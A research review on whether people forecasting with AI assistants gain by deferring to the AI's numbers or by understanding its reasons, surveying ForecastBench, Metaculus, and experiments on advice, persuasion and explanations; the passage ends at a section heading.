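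The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing people who had made the same decisions unaided. It was more accurate than showing people the advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people shown the advice adopted it. The tiebreaker rejected the AI's mistakes less often, 47% of the time compared with 80% for people shown the advice. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

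The separate procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from the second opinion rather than from keeping the judgments independent. A comparison in which two people both saw the AI's advice would help settle this.

It can also be worse than copying. If all the judgments are independent, the procedure's accuracy is PQ + P²(1 − Q) + P(1 − P)Q. For the book reviews this comes to about 95%, well above both the people and the AI. For the hotel reviews it comes to about 69%, far below the 87% that anyone could have had by accepting the AI's answer every time, because the tiebreaker was little better than a coin. (The independence assumption is also optimistic, since people and AIs often find the same cases difficult.)

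For probabilities, the equivalent procedure is to collect the person's and the AI's forecasts separately and have a third party combine them with the best fixed weight. The person then needs neither discernment nor understanding, and her forecast keeps whatever independent information it had. If many people instead revise toward the same AI before their forecasts are averaged, the average may lose some of that information.

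### How accurate are AI forecasters?

The gain from copying depends mostly on how much better the AI is than the person. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported results on the benchmark that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about several systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

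The best system came from Cassi AI. A test comparing its accuracy with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference of the observed size would not be unusual between equally good forecasters. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

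The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made them in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem with the extrapolation. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

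A more recent comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that regularly gives the same questions to AI bots and to a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it, so a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, gives the full series.

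| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the shortfall is about 0.3% and far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were ahead "by a large margin", which was true of the results up to 2025. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) did not report the spring result until September.

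This comparison avoids much of Good Judgment's objection. In the spring round, the Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, and Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. Individual Pros still did well in the summer, taking the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately. The choice of AI also mattered a great deal, since the near-tie was with a team of the ten best bots and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

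In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth in the open competition, which had hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had warned in August that such placings are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. The Pro comparisons are better evidence, and they suggest that the best bots and the best people are roughly equal.

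### Are the AIs copying too?

ForecastBench shows its forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A language model shown a market price is in much the same position as a person shown an AI's forecast, so we can ask of both how much they add to what they were shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The test is a little harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while the forecasters had seen one from ten days earlier. But even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no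 better than a forecaster who simply repeated that older, less accurate price.

ForecastBench also runs some basic models with and without the price. On its index, 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for answering 50% every time. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9. Like the people in Berger and colleagues' data, they gained a lot from the advice and would have gained more by accepting it whole. (These models lacked the research tools that the tournament entries have, so 51.5 understates what a good AI forecaster can do without a market.)

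The superforecasters also saw the price. On the 57 market questions from their round that have been settled, their average Brier score was better than the market's (0.0830 versus 0.1003), so they did add something. They never gave forecasts without seeing the price, so nobody can tell whether they had discernment or merely benefited from averaging the price with their own views. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, similarly finds that superforecasters added information to the price and leading language models added almost none, but its human evidence comes from this same round.

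A forecast that resembles a market price was not necessarily copied from it, as Dominus notes, because two good forecasters of the same event should often agree. An AI that did copy could still be a valuable advisor, because someone who has never looked at the market gets the market's accuracy by copying the AI. The criticism matters more when the person has already seen the price, because the AI may then add nothing. It also matters more when no market exists for the question, because the AI's record on market questions may overstate how good its advice will be.

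### Who gains from copying?

For a superforecaster using one of the best systems, the first term in the improvement formula is now close to zero. She can still benefit from averaging her forecasts with the AI's if they make different mistakes, but she should not copy it outright. For most people the first term is probably substantial, because superforecasters are much more accurate than ordinary forecasters. We would therefore expect ordinary people's scores to improve in an experiment that gives them a strong AI, even if all they did was copy it.

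Copying a weaker AI improves accuracy less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the systems that match top humans are usually specialised ones from forecasting companies, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Most people who ask an AI for a probability presumably use a general chatbot.

It may also be smaller on unusual questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Someone who asks an AI how likely rents are to fall if the housing bill passes therefore cannot tell from its tournament record how much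 weight to give its answer.

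## What happened when forecasters were given AI assistants?

In most experiments, forecasters became more accurate when a machine helped them. They could have achieved much of this improvement by copying the machine's answers, so the value of each experiment depends on what else the researchers recorded. The best-known chatbot experiment does not report what participants would have forecast before consulting the chatbot, which makes its results hard to interpret.

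### Before chatbots

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, organised the Hybrid Forecasting Competition before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the competition was meant to compare how well people and statistical models forecast geopolitical events, and to test whether seeing the models' forecasts would improve people's own.

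*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin et al., 2023) reports the results of SAGE, a system built for the competition. Over eight months, 1,085 people used it to forecast 398 questions. Its machine forecasts came from time-series models, which extrapolate from past values without providing reasons for the result.

SAGE was more accurate than a baseline of people without machine forecasts. But its final answers combined the machine forecasts with the people's, so it could have gained accuracy even if nobody had looked at the machine forecasts. Another SAGE comparison is better evidence about advice: Benjamin and colleagues found that skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts did better than those who saw only the historical data. Since the machine gave no reasons, most of this gain was probably due to deference, although seeing a number can also help a forecaster notice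 that she has misread a trend.

Researchers at the time worried mainly that people would use such models too little. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) starts from evidence that people often mistrust these models, and presents a way to estimate how much people trust a machine.

Schoenegger and colleagues describe a tool from the same period that supplied base rates instead of forecasts. In Atanasov and colleagues' "Human Forest" method, forecasters chose their own classes of similar past cases and looked up how often the event had happened in them. This is roughly how Paul used the AI on the housing bill. Forecasts made with the method were better than those of statistical models.

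### Six questions and three assistants

In November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. They kept 991, after removing those who failed an attention check or never used their assistant. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, five weeks away. Each received $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another $100. (Paying only the very best would have tempted people to gamble on extreme answers.)

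Everyone opened a chat page that looked like ChatGPT and had to send at least one message. After that they could use the assistant as much or as little as they liked. There were three versions:

- The well-prompted assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, with instructions to act as a superforecaster. It was to start from base rates, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a best estimate with a range.
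- The badly prompted assistant was the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. It would still give a forecast when someone asked for one.
- The control group's assistant was DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with instructions to be helpful but to provide no forecasts at all.

The researchers also asked both versions of GPT-4-Turbo for their own forecasts, giving them only the text of each question. The table shows the average error in each group, followed by the error of the AI's own forecast.

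| Question | Control group | Good prompt | Bad prompt | AI's own error, good prompt | AI's own error, bad prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants crossing the Mediterranean | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
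| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |
| Without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | | |

To make the questions comparable, Schoenegger and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They also cut off the most extreme 5% of errors at each end. They had planned to do this only in the control group, but extended it to the other groups because a few extreme answers had too much influence on the averages. On some questions, the averages differed between groups by a factor of up to a thousand.

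Across all six questions, errors were 24% lower with the well-prompted assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the badly prompted one. The difference between the two GPT-4-Turbo groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Schoenegger and colleagues reported 23% for both in an earlier version of the paper.

### The bitcoin question

The hash rate is the combined speed of the computers that maintain the Bitcoin network, measured here in trillions of calculations per second. Many participants seem to have confused it with bitcoin's price in dollars. Those with the badly prompted assistant were at most half as likely to give an answer that could have been a price, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher.

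Without this question, the well-prompted assistant reduces errors by 41% and the badly prompted one by 29%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Schoenegger and colleagues disclose that they chose to remove the question after seeing the data. Removing it seems reasonable, because when many people misread a question, their scores on it mostly reflect whether they misread it.

The AI's own forecasts of the hash rate were fairly good under both prompts, at about half the true value with the good prompt and about one and a half times the true value with the bad one. The typical user of the well-prompted assistant gave a forecast far from both figures, so she cannot have adopted a forecast like the one the researchers obtained, and she may never have asked the assistant for one.

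### Did the conversation make people think?

Schoenegger and colleagues argue that the AI's predictive ability cannot fully explain the gains, because the badly prompted assistant also helped people even though its own forecasts were worse on all six questions. They suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may have led people to deliberate more.

This compares the badly prompted assistant with the well-prompted one, but whether copying helps depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the person. Suppose the true number of flights is 10,000 and a participant guesses 100,000. An AI that is 46% too high forecasts 14,600. If she copies it, her error falls from 90,000 to 4,600, and if she moves only halfway, it still falls to 47,300. A poor forecast can be very useful to someone whose own guess is far off, and the wild answers in the data suggest there were many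 such people.

The table also gives some reason to think the accuracy of the AI's own forecasts mattered. The badly prompted assistant's forecasts were least wrong on the share index, flights and the hash rate, and on these questions its users' errors were 0.36 to 0.52 lower than the control group's. On the other three questions, its users' errors were at most 0.21 lower, and on the rouble they were higher than the control group's. Conversation alone would not obviously explain this pattern. But six questions are too few to establish it, and the well-prompted assistant's results do not follow it.

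The groups' median forecasts provide stronger evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues analysed them to see whether AI advice harms the wisdom of crowds. Over all six questions, the median's average error was 0.52 with the good prompt, 0.41 with the bad prompt and 0.55 in the control group. Without the bitcoin question, the errors were 0.11, 0.28 and 0.15. On those five questions, the badly prompted assistant made the group's median less accurate even though it made the average individual more accurate.

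When people move toward the same wrong number, their average error can fall while their median becomes less accurate. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people guess 10, 60, 95, 200 and 1,000. Their average error is 227, but their median is 95. An AI then gives them all an estimate of 150, and each moves halfway toward it. Their forecasts become 80, 105, 122.5, 175 and 575, so their average error falls to 119.5 while the median's error rises from 5 to 22.5. The AI's estimate has made the extreme guesses less wrong, but it has also biased every forecast toward 150. Independent deliberation would not normally move a group in the same wrong direction, although a shared bad argument could.

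Users of the badly prompted assistant did better on the share index and flights than users of the well-prompted one, which copying at equal rates still cannot explain. They may have copied more, because their assistant was told to be overconfident while the other gave ranges and arguments on both sides, and people may adopt a confident number more readily than a hedged one. If so, the badly prompted assistant helped by making its users defer more rather than think more.

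### Skill and difficulty

Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference between the gains of more and less skilled participants (p = 0.95 and 0.99 for the two assistants). If participants had been copying the AI, the least skilled should have gained most, because the AI's advantage over them was largest.

This is only weak evidence against copying, because the skill test barely identified the better forecasters and so cannot show much about who gains from AI. The test used three short probability questions, such as whether the US petrol price would exceed $4 a gallon by the end of the year, and participants' guesses about other people's answers. In the control group, the half rated as more skilled scored only 0.06 better on the main questions, and the difference was not significant.

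The researchers also found no clear difference in how much the assistants helped on hard and easy questions. When they left out the bitcoin question, the badly prompted assistant helped less on hard questions (p = 0.004), but that left only one hard question. It was about migrants, and the AI's own forecast for it was nearly six times too high.

### What the control group leaves open

The control group used a less capable model that was forbidden to forecast. Its members therefore had neither the AI's forecasts nor a capable model to discuss the questions with, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Separating them would require, for example, a group that could discuss the questions with GPT-4-Turbo without receiving any forecasts.

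Everyone in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, including the control group, had an AI assistant. They chose this control so that all participants would engage with the task to a similar degree. The experiment therefore didn't compare people using AI with people working alone, although *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) says participants did better with AI than alone. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an AI assistant could in principle make people less accurate than having no assistant, though they think this unlikely.

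The researchers also report no unaided forecasts on the six main questions, so readers can't calculate the weight of advice or compare participants with the copying benchmark. Even the low errors on flights among users of the badly prompted assistant could come from people who adopted its number or who used it to catch their own mistakes.

The assistant used in the experiment, GPT-4-Turbo, is also out of date. It had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. The systems that the Forecasting Research Institute has found to forecast about as well as superforecasters would give people much more accurate numbers to copy.

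### Arguing for right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions, which mixed trivia, forecasting questions and what the researchers call illusion questions. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person paid to persuade them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

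| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. An AI with these effects would have to argue for the right answer on more than 55% of questions to help people on average.

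Participants could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. If arguments only ever moved people toward the persuader's answer, about 41% of those who would have been wrong alone switched to the right answer, and about 22% of those who would have been right switched to the wrong one. These rates are close to the 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues found for following correct and incorrect advice. People who saw Claude's arguments seem to have been only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people in those studies.

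Claude's advantage over human persuaders may have come more from its confidence than from its reasons. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the humans did, and people more often followed persuaders who used more of them. Liu and colleagues estimate that this could account for about 1.5 points of Claude's 7.6-point advantage in how often people gave the answer it argued for. The evidence is only a correlation, and such words may go together with other features of the text, but it fits the suggestion that people copy an assistant more when it is overconfident.

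People became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the share who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed it to the right answer hardly changed. Participants who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it later followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Participants could notice bad arguments partly because they already knew some of the answers. If asked to forecast next month's inflation, they would have had less knowledge to check the arguments against.

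The averages combine all three types of question, so they don't estimate the effect on forecasting alone. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5, but it replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

### People who defer, confirm or reason

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (July 2026), Ming tried to distinguish the ways people use an AI. Ming presents the study, a pilot, as a source of hypotheses. In its main part, 78 participants from Berkeley, including 42 students, worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and the other fourteen each had one of four language models, ranging from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team received ten questions from a set of 30 on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money,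 and each member forecast individually.

Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had worked. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, exploring what might make the forecast wrong while it supplied data. Brier scores here are multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time scores 25.

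| Forecaster | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

The paper's opening summary says that people who deferred to the model matched it, but the results contradict this. The Automators scored 10.4, much worse than the 7.1 that the worst of the four models scored alone. If the Automators would have scored 14.7 unaided and moved a fixed share of the way toward forecasts that scored 5.5, moving less than halfway would have been enough to reach 10.4. They seem to have copied the models much less than their label implies, unless the models gave worse forecasts in conversation than alone.

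The 42 people with AI scored about 13.5 on average, only slightly better than the 14.7 of people without it. If they had all copied their models, they would have scored about 5.5. The Validators account for much of this gap, as they scored worse than someone who answers 50% to every question.

The Cyborgs' result is the most striking because it suggests that some people can reason with an AI and beat it, but there are several reasons for caution. Ming assigned the styles after watching people work, and the paper does not say whether the person doing the sorting knew their scores. Even before using the AI, the Cyborgs scored so much higher than the others on intellectual humility and curiosity that the groups hardly overlapped, so their results may reflect these differences more than how they used the AI. Their advantage over the models' average was also uncertain (p = 0.06).

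Participants may also have been able to copy the market price, which would have given them a score of about 3.5. The paper does not say whether they could see it. Ming plans to fix the time of each forecast relative to the market in a larger study.

The statistics raise further doubts. The analysis treats each person as a separate observation, even though teammates worked together on the same questions and nine people could come from as few as three teams. Ming also excluded one participant with a negative Brier score. A Brier score is a squared error and can't be negative, so this indicates a mistake in the data or the calculations.

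The scores of people without AI are surprisingly similar, too. Their 95% confidence interval is only 14.4 to 15.0, which implies that individual scores typically differed from the average by less than one point. A well-calibrated forecaster who always says 18% or 82% would have about the same average, but luck alone would typically move her score over ten questions by about 8 points. Ming notes that the low variation exaggerates some of the effects but doesn't explain why it is low.

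Another 30 people used a small model that Ming had adjusted to ask questions and withhold answers. Those who would otherwise have been Automators scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that the Automators' gain came from the model's answers, as would be expected if they were deferring. Nine of the 30 became Cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Users disliked the model, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10.

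### Other recent comparisons

Studies have also combined newer models' forecasts with human forecasts without giving people an assistant. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied predictions of how much money 30 technology ventures would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) reports that 346 experienced managers and three trained investors took part. The human forecasters' rankings correlated with the actual results at 0.04 to 0.45, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's reached 0.74. Combining Gemini's predictions with the best person's gave a lower correlation than Gemini's alone, at 0.67.

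Schoenegger and colleagues had anticipated such a result by comparing forecasting to chess, where a human partner could improve a computer's play for about ten years, until computers became much stronger than people. But the outcome still seems to depend on the subject. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how well prediction markets made up of human traders, AI traders or both predicted whether scientific findings would replicate. The human market did best in some fields and the mixed market did best in another. In one field, the AI market beat the mixed one by three correct predictions to two.

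Neither study shows how talking to an AI changes a person's forecast. Csaszar and colleagues combined predictions that people and models had made separately, and they note that the results might differ if people and models interacted while forming their predictions.

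## Do the AI's reasons improve forecasts beyond its number?

A chatbot usually gives its forecast and its reasons together, so either could be responsible when people become more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues' badly prompted assistant helped people although its own forecasts were poor, but its users could get both forecasts and reasons from it, so the result doesn't show which helped. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give some people only the forecast and others only the reasons.

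### Four groups and some faulty advice

Suppose a researcher randomly divides forecasters into four groups, and everyone makes an unaided forecast. One group then receives nothing, one receives the AI's number, one receives its reasons with the number removed, and one receives both. Everyone then forecasts again. The group that receives nothing shows how much people change their answers just because they are asked twice.

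On some questions, chosen at random, the researcher also plants a mistake in the advice. On the housing bill, she might supply a forecast of 95% instead of 70%, with reasons that describe an older bill. She can't judge the advice by the outcome alone, because even good forecasts of 70% are on the wrong side three times in ten.

The table gives the average final forecast for people whose unaided forecast is 40%, under two extreme assumptions. Under pure deference, people move halfway toward any number they see and ignore the reasons. Under pure understanding, they ignore a bare number, move to 55% when they read sound reasons, and notice when the reasons describe the wrong bill.

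| Group | Deference, sound advice | Deference, faulty advice | Understanding, sound advice | Understanding, faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Number only | 55% | 67.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Reasons only | 40% | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Both | 55% | 67.5% | 55% | 40% |

If the advice is sound, people who get both the number and the reasons end at 55% under either assumption. Most chatbot users get both, so their accuracy shows little about how they reached it. The results differ between the assumptions when people see only the number or only the reasons, or when they see both and the advice is faulty. Real forecasters would fall somewhere between the two assumptions.

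With this design, the researcher can measure the planted mistake's effect without waiting to see whether the bills pass, because she knows which way the mistake should push people's forecasts.

She also needs people to take the first forecast seriously, although they may expect help with the second. Kovach and colleagues, whose participants saw an AI's verdict without reasons, made the first and final answers equally likely to determine the bonus. (A later test without the AI would measure what people had learned, which Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, call a neglected advantage of taking advice.)

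### Reasons that imply a number or raise trust

It is hard to give an AI's reasons without also conveying its number. Paul raised his forecast because about 70% of bills at the same stage became law, and a reader who trusts the AI can adopt that 70% as easily as she could adopt a forecast. Reasons without figures still show which way the forecast leans. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) finds that nearly all the written rationales it analyses from forecasting tournaments align with the forecasts they accompany.

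People who see only the reasons might therefore be deferring to a number they have inferred. The researcher can test this by asking other people to guess the AI's forecast from the reasons. If their guesses average 68%, the reasons-only group has more or less seen the number. The planted mistakes also help, because people who defer to an implied 95% will move toward it, while people who understand the reasons should notice that something is wrong.

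Reasons can also make people trust the number more, even if nobody uses them to think about the question. Suppose deferring people move 70% of the way toward the AI's forecast after reading a long, fluent explanation, instead of halfway. With sound advice, they go to 61% instead of 55%, and if the AI is usually better than they are, their scores improve. A researcher who tested only sound advice might conclude that the reasons had helped them think. But with the faulty forecast of 95%, the same people go to 78.5% instead of 67.5%. Greater trust leads people to give more weight to any advice, whereas understanding should lead them to give more weight to good advice and less to bad advice.

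Researchers could measure this trust directly by adding a fifth group that sees the number with a text of the same length and style but no real argument.

### Early experiments on explanations

By 2020, several studies had found that people became more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in almost all of these studies, the AI alone would have been more accurate than people with its help. In one, people identified deceptive reviews with 74.6% accuracy with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. In such studies, anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would have made them more accurate, whether or not they understood the explanations.

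Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Each version of a task had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

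On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, so they combined their own judgment with the AI's. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations mainly increased trust in the AI.

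The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. They could learn this because the screen showed the right answer after every question.

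Few participants seem to have used the explanations to examine the AI's reasoning. In a sample of written comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned checking whether the AI's reasoning was valid. Another 29 said they used the explanations to skim the text faster.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If people don't examine advice by default, a designer can try to make them think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly on 75% of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

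| Condition | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI shown after answering, waiting or clicking | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately hardly ever found an ingredient that people without AI found about half the time. The obstacles reduced this harm but did not increase overall accuracy. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people facing an obstacle were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately, so they had become somewhat more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

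The figures combine the three obstacles, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show how much answering first helps by itself. No group in the experiment saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. The improvement was also less consistent among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it most.

The result matters for measuring deference. Participants in a judge-advisor experiment have to make their own forecast before seeing the advice. If this makes them think more critically, these experiments underestimate how much people defer when they open a chatbot and ask. A researcher could check by letting a random part of the sample skip the first forecast and comparing the two groups' final forecasts.

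### Explanations and sources from language models

A language model can write a full argument, which is a less crude kind of explanation than highlighted words. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was right on half of the questions. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

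| Shown with the answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. When the AI gave no sources, participants rated its explanations of wrong and right answers as almost equally good justifications (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Explanations also made participants less likely to have follow-up questions. When the AI was right and gave no sources, 28% of participants who saw an explanation had a follow-up question, compared with 71% of those who saw only the answer.

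Sources without an explanation, by contrast, made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. This is the pattern to expect if some people check the advice.

A test of overall accuracy could easily miss the difference between explanations and sources. Suppose people followed right and wrong answers as often as before, but the AI was right 80% of the time. They would be right about 58% of the time with bare answers, 66% with explanations and 65% with sources, compared with 80% if they copied every answer. Explanations and sources would look equally useful, although explanations would help only because people accepted more of the AI's answers, most of which were right.

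Some of the explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could catch the mistake without looking anything up. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. So some people were reading critically, but most accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers, so part of the difference could be because those three questions were easier.

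### Arguments without a number

All of these experiments showed people the AI's answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to having a reasons-only group, although its subject was common sense. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer to 100 everyday questions, which each had one right and one wrong answer. People rated how plausible an answer was from 1 to 5 after reading one or both of its arguments. The ratings from people who had read no argument came from an earlier study.

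The arguments changed people's ratings even though there was no number to defer to. On the two sets of questions, an argument against the right answer lowered its rating by 1.39 and 1.08 points, and an argument for the wrong answer raised its rating by 0.47 and 0.45. Reading both sides made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between their ratings of the two shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 in one set and from 1.9 to 1.5 in the other.

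Even an argument for a right answer lowered its rating, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean that it is only plausible. If so, the readers were inferring a level of confidence from the argument and adjusting to it. A reasons-only group has the same problem, because its members can infer the AI's confidence from its reasons.

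This test makes it hard for reasons to help, because people already know a lot about everyday situations and the arguments gave them no new evidence. But an AI can teach a forecaster something by telling her a fact she has never looked up, such as how often a certain kind of bill passes.

In a quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, a person or Claude argued for a right or wrong answer. This is closer to forecasting because some of the questions required forecasts, but participants always knew which answer the persuader favoured. Neither this quiz nor Palta and colleagues' experiment shows how forecasters respond to an AI's rationale when they can't see the AI's probability.

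Research on human advisors gives some reason to expect that adding explanations to estimates will help little. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it. If he is right, explanations should make people use advice more. But *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* found that neither this account nor the idea that people overrate themselves adequately explains why they give their own estimates so much weight. The advice in that study came from people, not an AI.

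### Following faulty answers

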